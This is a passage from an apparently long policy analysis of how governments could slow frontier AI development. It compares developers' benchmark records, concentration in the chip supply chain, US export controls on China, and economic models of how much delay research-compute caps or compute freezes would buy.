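| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.9 | 155.4–165.5 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 |

OpenAI set six of the seven records, but this count exaggerates its lead. xAI's Grok 4 equalled the record in July 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also beat the old record in February 2026, on the day OpenAI released a model that scored 0.3 points higher. In June, Claude Fable 5 fell 0.3 points short of GPT-5.5 Pro. The scores' uncertainty intervals are 9 to 12 points wide, so such small differences are weak evidence of which company was ahead. Epoch AI notes that all the companies that have led since 2023 are American,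 and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average.

### Why counts of models look so different

Counting all large models gives a different result. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses Epoch AI's data to count 164 frontier models released in 2025, including 79 from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index for developers was about 490, which is about what it would be if 20 companies had each released the same number of models.

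Akimitsu's "frontier" includes many models besides the record-setters, and each model counts equally however capable it is. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, the best Chinese model on the ECI in June 2026, scored 153.2, about 8 points below the record, but in a count of releases it would count as much as GPT-5.5 Pro. Some of the models also took far less compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, less than a tenth of Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5.

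Counting records instead of releases gives an HHI of about 7,500 for the seven records above, or 5,900 if Claude Opus 4.6 counts as an eighth. Seven or eight records are too few for a precise index, but the difference from the 490 for releases is large. Records better show who advances the frontier. The number of releases is more useful for judging how many organisations could continue if the leaders stopped, because it includes everyone who has recently trained a large model.

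Akimitsu also finds that production is becoming more concentrated by country, with an HHI of about 5,500 in 2026, though that figure is based on only 23 models. The HHI calculated from the Chinese and American shares for all of 2025 is just over 4,000.

In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, handled about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. Yet China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. OpenRouter is a single platform, and its figures exclude customers who buy directly from a developer or through a large cloud company. Revenue is a better indicator of who can pay for the next generation of models.

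### Methods, researchers and research compute

Some of the best-known methods came from the same few companies. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. But only four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training such models. A few famous cases can't show where most methods originate, especially since companies keep many of theirs secret.

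Indirect evidence suggests that at most a few thousand people do the research at Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic earned about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million. Their annualized revenues that spring were about $30 billion and $24 billion, which implies roughly 2,100 and 3,700 employees, many of whom do not do research.

However, these people can leave. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, and about three years later Anthropic had the highest-scoring model. A rule that applied only to named companies might lead some researchers to start new ones, though they would still need a lot of compute.

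Meta's experience suggests that money and chips are not enough to take the lead quickly. Meta owned more AI compute at the end of 2025 than OpenAI rented, and it offered top researchers very high pay, but its Muse Spark model scored 154.6 in April 2026, more than three points below the record at the time.

Like OpenAI, the Chinese developer Z.ai devotes a large part of its resources to research. Research compute made up 58 percent of its spending in the first half of 2025, according to Epoch AI estimates reproduced by the investment blog Awesome Capital (2026). Most research compute goes to work other than final training runs, such as experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Slowing a developer therefore means restricting its experiments as well as its largest training runs.

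### How few organisations would have to slow

The ECI scores allow a rough estimate of how much each company contributes to the frontier. If certain companies' models had not existed, the best model on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, would have been at a level that the actual leaders had passed some time before.

| Companies removed | Best remaining model | ECI | Time since a model first passed that score |
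|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 161.0 | 7 weeks |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 155.1 | 4 months |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Muse Spark (Meta) | 154.6 | 6 months |
| All American companies | Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | 153.2 | Nearly 7 months |

These times are approximate. The record score rose by about 1.3 points a month between August 2025 and April 2026, so an error of three points in a score shifts the result by more than two months. Release dates also don't show how long a company had a model internally before releasing it. The calculation assumes that the remaining companies would have progressed at the same speed without the others, although they might have gained the others' chips and customers or lost the chance to learn from them.

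A single company had far more influence over the pace of frontier development in 2023, when no other developer matched OpenAI's GPT-4 for about a year, than in mid-2026. By then, OpenAI could have delayed the frontier by only a few weeks if it had slowed down alone. A delay of about four months would have required Anthropic to slow down too, and a delay of six months would have required Google as well. A delay much longer than seven months would also have required Chinese developers to slow down.

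## Chokepoints in the making of AI chips

Most frontier developers, including many Chinese ones, depend on the same few suppliers for their chips. A government with authority over one of those suppliers could limit nearly all developers at once, whether or not they agreed to slow down. How long the limit lasted would depend on how quickly others could replace that supplier.

### From design to finished chip

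The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips. Akimitsu puts the leading company's share of AI chips at 86 percent. Voronoi's *Ranked* gives Nvidia only 65.5 percent of the computing power that the main designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, with Google at about 22 percent and AMD, Amazon and Huawei at 3 to 5 percent each. Much of the gap probably comes from the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Excluding those chips, Nvidia's share would be 89 percent.

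Nvidia is probably the easiest of the main suppliers to replace. Google's chips already run frontier models, and developers could switch to them by adapting their software. But Google, Amazon and AMD rely on the same manufacturer as Nvidia, so a developer that switched chip designers would still depend on the same later steps in production.

A factory prints the design onto silicon with a lithography machine. The most advanced production relies on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines from the Dutch company ASML, and these took decades to develop. Sastry and colleagues cite the view that other methods could produce high-end chips without EUV, but much less efficiently.

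TSMC of Taiwan runs most of the factories that make advanced chips for other companies. Samsung of South Korea had only about a tenth of that market in 2020, so it would have had to expand about tenfold to supply all of it. Akimitsu, citing research published in 2021, places 92 percent of the most advanced production in Taiwan. Both figures are old, and newer factories elsewhere may have lowered them.

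AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor. Three companies make all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. SK Hynix, the largest, has about 57 percent of the market. If it stopped production, the other two would have to more than double their output to replace its supply.

The last step, advanced packaging, joins the processor and the memory into a working chip. TSMC does about 90 percent of the kind of packaging that current AI chips require. A customer that found another company to make its processors might still need TSMC to package them.

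### How concentrated each step is

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index puts these steps on one scale. If $s_i$ is the market share of company $i$ in percent, then

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

In high-bandwidth memory, shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent give

$$57^2 + 22^2 + 21^2 = 3{,}249 + 484 + 441 = 4{,}174$$

Akimitsu calculates the index for several layers of the industry, using data available in July 2026. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same value, which is 2.4 for memory.

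| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip design software | Top three, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud services | Top three, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of frontier models | Top company, 19% | About 1,150 | 8.7 |

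Akimitsu's working paper has a single author, and some of its figures are better supported than others. The lithography score is reliable because Sastry and colleagues also describe ASML as the only maker of EUV machines. The packaging and memory scores each depend on one market-research firm's estimate of market shares. An error in either estimate would change the score but probably not the ranking. If TSMC had 80 percent of advanced packaging instead of 90, the index would still be at least 6,400.

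The cloud score measures revenue from all cloud services, an imperfect guide to who owns AI chips. It happens to fall within the range of 1,200 to 1,500 calculated earlier from chip ownership. The score for model use comes only from the routing service OpenRouter.

Akimitsu gives no concentration index for AI chip designers. Voronoi's market shares produce an index of about 4,800, while Akimitsu's 86 percent share for the market leader would put it at 7,400 or more. By either estimate, chip design is much more concentrated than cloud services, although Nvidia's customers have more alternatives than ASML's.

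The index also does not measure how long it would take to replace a supplier. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, scores 9,804 because China produces about 99 percent of the world's supply. But gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and other countries could recover it by adding equipment to existing refineries. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing aluminium ore and zinc processing could yield five times current production. Adding the equipment would take some years of investment, but replacing ASML would require mastering one of the hardest manufacturing technologies in the world.

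China has already used its position in gallium supply, requiring export licences in 2023 and banning exports to the United States in 2024. It later suspended the ban, and the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. A government that cut off another country's chips would have to expect similar retaliation.

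Raising the price of such an input does much less than withholding it. Akimitsu expresses this through the input's share of the product's cost, $\theta$. For a small price change,

$$\text{percentage change in product cost} \approx \theta \times \text{percentage change in input price}$$

If a material makes up one percent of a chip's cost, a 10 percent rise in the material's price makes the chip only about 0.1 percent more expensive. A tax on gallium would therefore barely affect AI development, while a complete loss of supply could stop chip production.

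### A halt in deliveries leaves existing chips running

A supplier controls the supply of new chips but usually not the chips already in data centres, which can keep running for years. If no new chips arrived, developers could go on training and serving models, but their total computing power would stop growing.

The flow matters a great deal while the stock is growing quickly. If the stock grows by a factor of $g$ in a year, the share of it that is less than a year old at the end is

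$$1 - \frac{1}{g}$$

The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of the year. This is close to the longer trend of 3.3 times a year since 2022, reported in Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. At that rate, 70 percent of the stock is always less than a year old. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the total even if no chips wore out.

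The effect of a supply cutoff depends on where in the chain it happens. If ASML stopped delivering machines, TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it has. The stock of AI chips would still grow, but by roughly the same amount each year instead of multiplying. If TSMC stopped delivering chips, the stock would hardly grow at all.

The table below compares these cases in millions of H100e, starting from the 20 million that makers had sold by the end of 2025. The column for a cut in machines assumes that chip output stays at its level from the last quarter of 2025, when makers shipped about 4.5 million H100e, according to Voronoi.

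| Time | No cut, stock doubles yearly | No cut, stock triples yearly | No new lithography machines | No new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| One year later | 40 | 60 | 38 | 20 |
| Three years later | 160 | 540 | 74 | 20 |

After one year without new chips, the world would have between a third and a half of the compute it would otherwise have had. After three years, it would have between 4 and 13 percent. The lower figure assumes that the stock would otherwise keep tripling each year for three years, which is unlikely because money and factories are limited.

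Stopping only the machines would have almost no effect in the first year if the stock would otherwise have doubled. The effect might be even smaller than the table suggests, because TSMC could move some production from phone chips to AI chips, and better designs could get more computing power from each wafer. A government that wanted to slow AI within a year would have to stop chips, because a limit on machines would take longer to matter.

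Even a complete halt in chip deliveries would not immediately reduce working compute. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 million of the 20 million H100e were still waiting to be installed at the end of 2025. Installing them would have raised working compute by a quarter. It would then have declined slowly as chips failed. If a tenth failed each year, the 20 million would shrink to about 15 million after three years.

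If the supply of new chips halted, the leading developers could also keep growing by taking over other users' chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025. They could quadruple that by renting a little under 60 percent of the world's stock, if they could outbid the other customers and existing contracts allowed it. Quadrupling it again would take more than twice as many chips as the world had. A halt in supply might therefore take a year or more to limit the companies doing most of the frontier work.

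### US export controls on China

US restrictions on chip exports to China are the main real-world test of cutting off a supply of compute. Since 2022 the United States has blocked sales of Nvidia's best chips and of advanced chipmaking machines, but it has changed the rules repeatedly.

- In October 2022 the US government introduced controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) expanded them a year later.
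- In December 2024 the Bureau extended its reach to more products made outside the United States, through its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).
- In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration never enforced it.
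- During 2025 the government tightened its controls on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had been selling in China, and official Nvidia exports there paused, according to Epoch AI.
- In January 2026 the government began to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) capped shipments of each product to China at half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States.
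- In November 2026 the government restricted the renting of chips abroad to Chinese companies.

China's share of the world's AI chips fell while these controls were in force, to just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. The controls probably contributed, since Chinese companies could not buy the chips that American companies were buying in large numbers. But American spending on data centres was also rising very fast, so China's share might have fallen somewhat without any restriction.

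Chinese manufacturers have replaced only part of the missing supply. Although Huawei has overtaken Nvidia in China, it shipped the equivalent of only about 132,000 H100 chips in the last quarter of 2025, or 3 percent of the total in Voronoi's ranking. Nvidia shipped 22 times as much. China's lack of access to EUV machines makes this gap harder to close, which suggests that the restrictions on machines have strengthened those on chips.

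Chinese companies also got foreign compute by smuggling chips and by legally renting them abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the rented chips provided about 24 percent of China's AI compute by late 2026, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The think tank projected that this share could reach a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

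To limit remote access, the November 2026 rule requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 chips. That is far below the 10,000 or more that a frontier training run needs. Digitally linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across them, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media.

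Unlike most export rules, this one also affects chips already in place. Data centres with large Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence or drop those customers. If the rule ended all remote access, and if the 24 percent estimate is right, China would lose about a quarter of its AI compute. If its remaining compute then doubled every year, China would be back at its old total in about five months, though it would still have less than if it had kept remote access. How much Chinese developers lose depends on enforcement, which is uncertain, according to Mint.

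Enforcement may not be steady. In 2026 the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Nvidia later reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter ending in October.

Nvidia stopped its US-approved shipments of H200 chips to China without saying why. About 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so these chips could have increased the compute that Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025 by more than half. The Chinese government was holding them back because it wanted its technology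 companies to buy domestic processors.

### Slowing a rival and slowing AI as a whole

The US controls were meant to slow AI development in China. The November rule aims to limit the use of American chips to train China's best models, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). The January rule also protected American growth by allowing exports to China only if they did not take factory capacity away from chips for American customers.

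The world's AI compute kept growing by about 3.3 times a year while the controls were in force. Chips that Nvidia could not sell in China could go to buyers elsewhere, and the November rule may have the same effect on rented chips. According to Mint, American companies could take over some of the Southeast Asian capacity that Chinese customers have to give up. If they use it for frontier research, the restriction could speed up American developers while slowing Chinese ones.

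So the controls provide evidence that a government can keep large numbers of chips from a rival for several years, though with considerable leakage. They provide little evidence about slowing AI everywhere, which would require fewer chips in total or limits on what all developers do with them.

People would probably evade a worldwide limit on production differently from export controls. Smugglers can supply China because other countries legally buy the same chips in huge numbers. If factories made fewer chips, there would be fewer to divert, and anyone who wanted to evade the limit would have to build a hidden or foreign supply chain, which would be much harder than shipping servers through a third country. But a production limit would cost Nvidia, TSMC and their American customers far more than the loss of the Chinese market, so they would have stronger reasons to oppose it.

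The United States already has some of the legal powers it would need for a broader restriction. Under the November rule, chip factories and packaging companies anywhere in the world need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the US government has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as authorised (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The rule is meant to stop chips from reaching China through intermediaries. A government could use similar licences to limit the total number of chips, but it would have to refuse companies such as Nvidia and Google, which the present rules favour. It would also need Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to cooperate, or enough pressure to make their companies comply.

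## How much delay a cut in compute buys

A restriction on chip supply slows the growth of a developer's compute, while a cap on capability research takes away part of the compute the developer already has. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has published a model that can estimate how many months of delay either restriction would cause. Several of its inputs are guesses, but the model is simple enough that readers can see which guesses matter.

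### From research compute to an arrival date

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a developer during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months. The developer's compute doubles every six months, and half of it goes to capability research.

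Capability $F$ rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, at the speed

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

Here $K$ is the developer's total compute, $x$ is the share used for research, and $\phi(F)$ is how much a model of capability $F$ helps researchers, so it rises as models improve. The exponent $\varepsilon$ is the research elasticity, the percentage by which research speeds up when research compute rises by one percent. Gan sets it at 0.5. At that value, quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, and halving research compute lowers the speed to 71 percent of what it was.

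Dividing both sides by $\phi(F)$ leaves only $(xK)^{\varepsilon}$ on the right, which Gan calls research capacity. Getting from 0 to 1 therefore takes a fixed total of research capacity, added up over time. A developer with a smaller research share adds to the total more slowly and has to continue for longer. It arrives when its total equals the full-speed total:

$$x^{\varepsilon}\left(e^{\gamma T(x)} - 1\right) = x_0^{\varepsilon}\left(e^{\gamma T_0} - 1\right)$$

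- $T(x)$ is the number of months until arrival if the research share is $x$ throughout.
- $x_0$ is the full-speed research share, 50 percent.
- $T_0$ is the full-speed arrival time, 18 months.
- $\gamma$ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, which equals $\varepsilon$ times the growth rate of compute.

If compute doubles every six months and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, research capacity doubles every twelve months. So $\gamma = \ln 2/12$, or about 0.058 per month, and $e^{\gamma T}$ equals $2^{T/12}$. The function $\phi$ does not appear because the 18 months already include its effect.

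If the developer halves its research share to 25 percent, $(x_0/x)^{\varepsilon}$ is $\sqrt{2}$, so

$$2^{T/12} = 1 + \sqrt{2}\,(2^{1.5} - 1) = 1 + 1.414 \times 1.828 = 3.586$$

and $T$ is 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1. For a cap of 15 percent, the factor $\sqrt{2}$ becomes $\sqrt{50/15} = 1.826$. The right-hand side is then 4.338, and $T$ is 25.4 months. Gan also calculates that a 7.7 percent share would stretch the period to 30 months, and the formula reproduces that.

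The calculation is different if compute stops growing. Research capacity then stays at its starting level, so the time needed is the fixed total divided by that level:

$$T = \frac{e^{\gamma T_0} - 1}{\gamma} = \frac{1.828}{0.0578} = 31.7 \text{ months}$$

Here $\gamma$ is still the growth rate in the undisturbed case, because that is what determines the total. The table adds some further cases.

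| Case | Arrival (months) | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 18.0 | – |
| Research share cut to 25% | 22.1 | 4.1 |
| Compute doubles every 12 months instead of 6 | 22.5 | 4.5 |
| Research share cut to 15% | 25.4 | 7.4 |
| Research share cut to 7.7% | 30.0 | 12.0 |
| Compute stops growing, share unchanged | 31.7 | 13.7 |
| Compute stops growing, share cut to 15% | 57.8 | 39.8 |

### Growth undoes a cut in the research share

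Stopping the growth of a developer's compute delays it more than three times as long as halving the share of its compute that goes to research. At full speed, its compute grows eightfold in 18 months, so it does most of the research with chips it did not have at the start. A developer whose research share is halved still gets all those chips, and after six months it has as much research compute as it would have had on the first day without the cut. To cause the same 13.7-month delay by cutting the share alone, a regulator would have to lower it from 50 percent to about 6 percent.

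There is also a limit to what a cut in the share can achieve. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan points out that a developer who starts a year late can repeat the full-speed path exactly with an eighth of its compute instead of half, because compute has quadrupled in the meantime. That developer arrives 12 months late. Another developer that devotes an eighth of its compute to research from the first day must arrive earlier than that, since it has done a year's extra work. A fourfold cut therefore delays arrival by less than 12 months. More generally, if compute doubles every $D$ months,

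$$\text{delay} < D \times \log_2\frac{x_0}{x}$$

With a doubling time of six months, halving the share delays arrival by at most six months, and cutting it from 50 to 15 percent delays arrival by at most 10.4 months. These limits hold for any research elasticity and any length of takeoff period, provided that the developer's other inputs do not shrink. They are useful because nobody knows the elasticity well. The next table shows the delay in months for other values, with the full-speed period held at 18 months.

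| Research elasticity | Share cut to 25% | Share cut to 15% | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 7.4 | 13.7 |
| 0.75 | 5.0 | 8.9 | 25.4 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 42.6 |
| Upper limit | 6.0 | 10.4 | None |

The elasticity affects the estimated delay much more for a freeze than for a cap. Changing it from 0.25 to 1 shifts the estimate by five months for a 15 percent cap and by three years for a freeze.

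The advantage of a freeze depends on how fast compute would otherwise have grown. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the growth of OpenAI's compute stock at about 2.2 times a year, a doubling every ten and a half months. At that rate, a 15 percent cap delays arrival by more than a freeze does, 9.6 months compared with 6.5. However, OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, which is the rate Gan assumes. If the lower figure refers to the dollar value of the stock, computing power grew faster than 2.2 times a year. But Epoch AI also estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time needed to build the next cluster, so growth may well slow. Caps on the research share would then buy more time than they do now.

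Timing matters even more. In Gan's scenario, the developer takes about 15 months to get halfway up the capability scale and only three months to cover the rest. A 15 percent cap imposed in month 15 would delay arrival by 2.1 months. A freeze at the same time would delay it by about a week, because little growth is left to prevent.

Restrictions on chip supply may buy little delay, because the leading developers could keep expanding for a while with rented chips. If deliveries stop on the first day of the takeoff period but a leading developer's compute still quadruples over the next 12 months before it stops growing, arrival slips only from 18 months to 19.2. To delay arrival by a year, a government would have to stop deliveries well before the takeoff period began, or also prevent the leading developers from taking over other users' chips.

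The assumed length of the period has a similar effect. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's published forecasts for this period have medians between 9 and 18 months, with long tails of several years. If the period would last 9 months at full speed, a 15 percent cap delays arrival by 5 months, and a freeze delays it by less than 3. If it would last 36 months, the cap delays arrival by a little over 9 months and the freeze by about 7 years.

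### Slower compute growth and time horizons

The arrival formula covers one developer during a future period. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, starts from past data instead. Its rule that time horizons grow in proportion to compute is based on an explicit theory of where better methods come from.

They assume that the time horizon $Y$ depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by algorithmic efficiency $A$. Efficiency in turn improves through experiments:

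$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

$E$ is the compute spent on experiments. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much more experimentation speeds up discovery, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If experimental compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency settles down to growing $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast. Training and experiments each take a constant part of research compute, so

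$$\text{growth of } Y = s\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) \times \text{growth of research compute}$$

where $s$ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by one percent and methods stay the same. Slower compute growth therefore reduces both parts of progress in the same proportion, the part from larger training runs and the part from better methods.

In this theory, a single cut followed by normal growth has a milder effect. If a developer halves its research compute once, the time horizon eventually returns to its old growth rate, and every later milestone is delayed by the time compute takes to double. That is the same upper limit as in Gan's model, although the two theories describe progress differently.

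Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to test whether $s$ is constant, as the theory requires. Each family contains models of several sizes that the developer trained with nearly the same methods. If $s$ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope for both families. Across 30 data points, a single slope explained 90.6 percent of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The figure rose to 94.9 percent after a correction for the balance between model size and training data, which Meta had not kept constant.

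The fit is good, but it tests only how the time horizon responds to training compute, not the part of the theory that says experiments drive better methods. The researchers inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores, and they measured the Llama models directly but less carefully than is usual. The line also flattens somewhat for the largest models. If that continued, extra compute would lengthen the time horizon less than the forecast assumes, and losing it would cause less delay.

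The forecast combines OpenAI's spending on research compute since 2018 with the company's projections to 2030. In those projections, compute grows at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. In this scenario, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continues. For AI that succeeds 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the years of slower growth.

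The dates depend on a trend that ended in 2025, so the four-year gap between them is more informative than either date. The gap holds only if software alone does not accelerate progress. If AI systems doing research could keep improving methods on a fixed stock of chips, slower compute growth would cause a much shorter delay. Human researchers could also shorten the delay. When Whitfill and colleagues add them to the equation, progress falls in proportion to compute only if research staff growth slows too.

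### Why another estimate comes to a year

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that developers move compute from capability research to customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean work at the AI Futures Project, whose scenario supplied several of Gan's inputs. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration in which AI improves AI) by a year. Gan's formula gives 7.4 months for the same cap.

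Part of the difference arises because the developer in Larsen and Dean's example puts 64 percent of its compute into capability research before the cap, not 50. Starting from 64 percent, a cut to 15 percent raises the delay in Gan's formula to 9.1 months. The higher starting share is plausible. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Those uses include safety research and other internal work, so the capability share was lower.

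The starting date may explain most of the rest. If the cap begins well before AI can automate machine-learning engineering, it slows more than the final 18 months of progress. For progress that would take 36 months at full speed, the formula gives a delay of 11.4 months. If compute doubles every six months, a cut from 64 to 15 percent can delay progress by at most 12.6 months. The delay could be longer if compute growth slows or the cap also reduces other inputs.

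Larsen and Dean's cap covers compute used for experiments, data generation, training and the AI systems that assist researchers inside the company, as well as any work that improves capabilities as a side effect. A narrower definition would let more research escape the cap and shorten the delay, though it is unclear whether auditors could apply this one. Larsen and Dean think a one-year delay would most likely fail to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to prepare a more durable policy.

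The forecasts may also differ in how strongly progress responds to compute. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a modified version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. It estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would make progress about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. An elasticity of 0.5 would make progress only $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times slower, just below that interval.

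The post gets a larger effect because a cut in compute does two kinds of damage. The developer discovers better methods more slowly, and it also has less compute with which to train models using them. Suppose that the cut reduces research effort by a factor $m$, and that ideas get harder to find at the rate $\beta$, as in the equation for algorithmic efficiency above. The slower developer can still reach any given capability, but it needs better methods to do so on less hardware, and by then further improvements are harder to find. The post's assumptions lead to a slowdown of

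$$N = \left(m \times 10^{\beta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}$$

The slowdown $N$ equals $m$ if ideas do not get harder to find ($\beta = 0$), and approaches the full factor of ten if they get harder to find very quickly. For example, $m = 3.2$ and $\beta = 1$ give a slowdown of 5.6. So the post's result does not require a high elasticity of research effort. Gan's single exponent has to cover both kinds of damage, and 0.5 may be too low for that.

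Multiplying Gan's 18 months by six would be a mistake, because the 18 months already include an eightfold rise in compute, whereas the post compares a developer whose compute is frozen with one whose compute is first cut tenfold and then frozen. If growth continues after a tenfold cut, Gan's formula gives a delay of 15 months, and the upper limit is 20. The post also treats training as one continuous run. A developer that had to train a new model from scratch would lose more time, according to the post.

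### Whether better methods need large amounts of compute

All these estimates assume that less compute also slows the discovery of better methods. Otherwise, developers could make up for missing chips by using the remaining ones more efficiently. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this assumption by examining how much compute past discoveries had required.

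He listed 36 innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. All concern pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. For each one, he used the original publication to estimate the total FLOP that its experiments used and the combined speed of the hardware. He then counted how many of the innovations would have stayed under various caps.

About half of the innovations would have been possible under either of two very strict caps, one limiting total operations to the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and the other limiting hardware to eight H100 chips. The transformer itself took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP and a single machine with eight processors. Nine of the innovations used a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and needed no full training run to confirm. Some of those nine still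 needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. By the same reasoning, he doubts that US export controls slow it in rival countries.

A 15 percent cap on a frontier developer would block almost none of these experiments. At the end of 2025, the cap would have left OpenAI about 260,000 H100-equivalents for capability research. If such a cap slows the discovery of methods, it must do so by reducing the number of experiments the developer can run.

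Barnett's catalogue can't show how large that effect is. It counts only published experiments that succeeded, so it leaves out failed attempts and the leading companies' secret methods. It also leaves out later work to confirm that a method still helps in large models, and everything that happens after pretraining. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully and look for ideas that need less of it to test.

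Among innovations that used a significant number of operations, compute also grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trend continues, the medians for such innovations in 2028 will be around $10^{24}$ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level would be less extreme than one at eight chips, but still far below the compute of a frontier developer. The trend may reflect how much compute researchers had available more than how much they needed.

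Other evidence suggests that many improved methods help mainly at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites research that found faster algorithmic progress for frontier-sized training runs than for small ones. It also considers an extreme case in which better methods raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, if compute stopped growing, capability would eventually stop rising even if researchers kept inventing methods.

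Another possible explanation for the same evidence is that researchers found methods that suit large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. A lasting limit on compute would give them a reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do. A freeze might then slow progress a lot at first and less once researchers had changed direction.

### Could AI accelerate without more chips?

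If AI progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, that would undermine the estimates of what a freeze can achieve. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls a shortage of compute the best objection to the idea that this could happen. Cunningham and colleagues try to work out how close developers are to such a self-sustaining acceleration.

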